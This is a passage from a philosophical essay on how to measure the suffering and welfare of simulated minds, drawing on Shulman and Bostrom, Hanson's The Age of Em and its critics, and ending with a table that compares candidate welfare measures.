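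Suppose they did all this and found every figure in the example correct. The village would still have better affect and more hours of pain. People who agreed about what everyone felt could therefore still disagree about what matters most. Someone who thinks enjoyable hours can make up for painful ones might choose the village, while someone who thinks preventing severe pain comes first would choose the city.

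They might also disagree about whether anything besides feelings matters. Prati and Senik cite a 2012 study by Benjamin and colleagues in which the aim of being as happy as possible explained people's choices in only 80% of cases. In the other cases, people seem to have given up some happiness for something else they wanted. A hedonist and a desire theorist could disagree about whether these people ended up worse off, and measuring the people's feelings would not settle the disagreement.

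### Contentment by design

People's reports about their own lives are imperfect, but normally nobody else decides what people will report. Simulated people have a maker, who may want a good result. He could make the village woman's tooth hurt less. He could instead lower her aspirations, so that she no longer expects a night without pain. Or he could change only what she says to the traveller. Any of these changes could raise her rating from 4 to 7, but only reducing the pain would make her nights easier.

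A faithful ancestor simulation gives its maker less scope to shape how its inhabitants judge their own suffering. If he reproduces a woman of 1750 and changes nothing, her judgement is as reliable as the original woman's. The more he alters her mind, the less he can learn from her judgement about whether he has treated her well.

Shulman and Bostrom describe how a designer could build a mind whose main wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, this mind fares very well and needs almost no resources. Some desire theorists count only desires that a person endorses or has feelings about, but a designer could add the endorsement and the feelings.

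Digital minds could also be designed to score highly on objective lists of what makes a life good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which a designer could combine in the most efficient way. Digital minds could also begin life knowing what is right and always wanting to do it, and so never do wrong. If such minds score far above us, that may be because they live better, or because we wrote the list for beings who have to struggle for these things.

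Designed pleasure can also be real. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could loosen the limits that boredom and tolerance set on human enjoyment. The designer could then adjust hedonic adaptation too. A mind without it might enjoy its thousandth dinner as much as its first, but it might also find its thousandth night of toothache as bad as the first. If the designer truly removes someone's pain, a measure of affect ought to show the improvement.

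The answer is less clear when we change the wishes of someone who already exists. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who is happily married and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He imagined being offered a pill that would make him lose interest in all of these and spend his days reading about science, and he would be even happier. The essay argues that if he would rather keep his current attachments, taking the pill could be worse for him, however happy it made him. The new wishes would exist only because he took the pill, so they should not outweigh those he had before.

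This differs from overruling a child who refuses to see a dentist, because the child will grow up and have reason to be glad of the treatment. The man who never takes the pill will never have the wishes that would count in favour of taking it. The essay defends "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy people's preferences but neutral to create new preferences and satisfy them. On such a view, a simulator who made the village woman stop wanting her dead children back would not make up for her loss. Building a villager who wanted little from the start would not count in his favour either. But this objection would not apply if he took away the woman's toothache, because she already wanted it gone.

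Consent has the same weakness as contentment, since a designer can produce it by choosing a mind's preferences. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people could permissibly design digital minds to support certain privileges for human beings. A possible objection, they say, is that this engineers preferences to secure agreement, which they compare to genetically engineering a child to be obedient. They also note two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default, and might be able to do so without leaving conflicting wishes suppressed.

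Sparing a mind inner conflict would be kinder to it, but would also make its consent weaker evidence that an arrangement is good. If an engineered child grows up to resent her parents' plans, people can see that something has gone wrong. A mind without conflicting wishes would agree to a bad arrangement as calmly as to a good one.

### Hanson on life at subsistence level

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines a future economy that depends on such minds. Companies scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or "ems", which feel and behave like the people they come from. Because copying an em is cheap, competition pushes wages down to no more than about four times the cost of running one. Most ems work nearly all the time, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task.

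Hanson thinks this would be less terrible than it sounds. According to the book's website, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Wages near subsistence have been normal for most of human history. Ems would be poor in that sense, but they need not go hungry, fall ill or feel pain, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Since nearly all of them would be poor, poverty would not carry the low status it does in a rich society.

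Whether ems are poor depends on the measure. *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book of the same name, argues that one could just as plausibly call them rich compared with people today but burdened by high living expenses. The reviewer doesn't believe any objective unit of value could show either description to be false.

Caplan argues in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the appeal to history backfires, because parents who learned that their child would live at subsistence level would not feel better for hearing that most people, and nearly all animals, have lived that way. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) similarly reports that people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it. But this evidence comes from people who can go hungry or fall ill, so it does not count against Hanson's claim about simulated workers,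 who can do neither.

Caplan has a stronger objection to the claim that ems would be free of pain. If the people who run ems can inflict pain, they might use it to make ems work. Hanson had anticipated this, and answered that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it motivates workers poorly. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. So the absence of pain in Hanson's scenario depends on whether ems are free to leave, as well as on the technology.

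Caplan also expects companies to copy the humblest and most uncomplaining workaholics they can find. This selection would produce a contented workforce without anyone editing a mind. If those workers really enjoy the life, their high ratings of it are accurate, but the ratings would not show that it would suit anyone else.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) describes a way to produce contentment through memory. A company lets one em take a holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of this em, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy works cheerfully because it remembers a life of constant holidays.

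The copies' own ratings of their lives would be badly misleading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a holiday feels like +6 for each of its 16 waking hours and work feels like +1. The holiday adds 96 points of affect a day and the copies' work adds 24,000, so the average hour is barely above +1. Yet all thousand copies would rate their lives close to +6 because they remember the same holidays, so a researcher who averaged their ratings would count one em's pleasure a thousand times.

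Alexander also fears that companies would strip away love, leisure and every thought unrelated to the task at hand. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that breaks, wandering thoughts and love help people to work well, so competition would not remove them all. He adds that we already admire many people who work most of the time, and that Alexander himself writes long essays on top of a demanding job. This is a fair defence of a life devoted to work, but it does less to answer the worry about what companies might do once they learn which parts of a mind they can do without.

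In a 2016 comment on Econlib, Hanson also rated possible futures himself, on a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best). He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the age of ems. He stressed that he claimed expertise on facts, not values. His 5 partly reflects the chance that civilisation will continue, so it can't be compared with an em's rating of her own life.

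### Can two minds share a scale?

Unless we only count hours, comparing suffering in the village and the city requires a scale that applies to both populations, and there may be no such scale. Perhaps a pain has an intensity only relative to the other things the same mind can feel. We could then say that the woman's toothache is halfway to the worst pain she can feel, but not that it is worse than a city-dweller's headache.

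The problem is most precise for preferences. Economists can infer how strongly someone prefers one thing to another from the gambles she accepts. But if a set of utility numbers *U* fits all her choices, then so does

a × U + b

for any positive *a* and any *b*. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the strength of a preference is defined only in relation to the same person's other preferences. If we multiplied all the village woman's numbers by ten, they would describe her choices just as well, but in a sum of everybody's utility she would count for ten times as much.

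One remedy is to put everyone on the same scale, for instance with 0 for the worst thing that could happen to them and 1 for the best. Shulman and Bostrom object that methods which give all preferences equal weight could count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind. These methods also ignore the emotions by which we normally judge how much someone wants something. Another possibility is to set the weights by bargaining, but then anyone without bargaining power would count for little, and people simulated on someone else's computer have very little of it.

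Equal ranges would also be easy to abuse. Suppose a simulator builds a guard whose worst possible experience is an itch. The guard's itch would then count as much as a villager being burned alive.

Someone who thinks intensity is relative might reply that we call what the guard feels an itch only because we imagine feeling it ourselves, and that for the guard nothing could be worse. But suppose the simulators remove the village woman's capacity for the worst pain, which she would never have felt anyway. Her toothache is now closer to the worst pain she can feel, so on the relative view it has become more intense, although she notices no difference. That is hard to believe, which suggests that a pain's intensity does not depend only on the range of pain a person can feel.

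The intensity of a pain might depend on how much of the mind's attention it takes up. A pain that drove out every other thought would then be as intense as pain can get, in any mind. Shulman and Bostrom consider this idea but think that a larger and more conscious mind could contain more of such an experience. If so, two minds fully absorbed in pain could still suffer different amounts.

The objection is much weaker against comparisons between villagers and city people than against comparisons between minds of different designs. In a faithful simulation, villagers and city people all have human brains. If two such brains were in exactly the same state, it would be strange if one hurt more than the other. No two people are ever in exactly the same state, but similar states should at least allow rough comparisons. The simulator can examine those states, but he has no such guide for a mind he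 invented.

Even without a common scale, the simulator could make some comparisons. He could ask each person which hours she would rather have spent unconscious, and count those hours. Because this method compares lengths of time, it does not require one person's rating of 7 to mean the same as another's, but it would miss the difference between a bad hour and a terrible one.

### Choosing a measure

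A measure of suffering for simulated people should not be easy to satisfy by engineering them to be content. It should also count equal experiences equally and reflect what the inhabitants themselves value. The candidate measures vary widely in how well they meet these criteria.

| Measure | Resists engineered contentment? | Counts equal experiences equally? | Respects the inhabitants' values? |
|---|---|---|---|
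| Own ratings | No | No | Yes, if they are honest |
| Common-scale ratings | Only if the change is in how people use the scale | Not always, as people may value the same experience differently | Yes, if they are honest |
| Summed affect | Yes, if simulators observe feelings directly | Yes, if minds share a scale | Only where values affect feelings |
| Hours in pain | Less well, as a designer could separate pain from behaviour | Mostly | Only where values affect feelings |
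| Capabilities | Yes | No | Only if they help to choose the list |
| Mill's judge | Yes, unless someone engineers the judge | Not always | Partly |
| Harsanyi's judge | No, because she takes on the engineered tastes | Only if their owners have the same tastes | Yes |
| Simulators' standard | Yes | No | No |

Harsanyi's judge adopts the villager's tastes, while Mill's need not. If the simulators built the villager to love her toothache, Harsanyi's judge will love it too. Mill's judge can see that something is wrong, but may also dismiss a faith or way of life that the villager has good reason to value.

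No measure passes every test. For suffering, the best choice is affect, with the hours of severe pain listed separately so that pleasant hours cannot hide them. The simulator should observe feelings as directly as he can rather than rely on what people say or how well they keep working. This choice follows from the argument about the two identical nights of toothache. If the two nights are equally bad, a measure of suffering must score them equally, and people's own ratings, capabilities and the simulators' standard do not guarantee that. The choice assumes that the simulator can tell what his people feel, which may be impossible if their minds are very unlike his.

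Affect is an incomplete measure of welfare, however, and a simulator who used it alone might change people's lives in ways they would hate. If the villagers care more about their church than about an easier week, he should take this into account when deciding what to change. Their ratings and choices are useful evidence of what they care about, unless he designed the answers.

He can also make many improvements without deciding whether the village or the city is better off. Suppose he repairs the villagers' teeth, and their 8 hours of toothache a week become mildly pleasant. Their affect rises from 284 to 332 points, and their hours in pain fall from 12 to 4. Their own ratings may stay at 7 if they had stopped counting toothache against their lives. He has no reason under any of the other measures to leave the teeth as they were.
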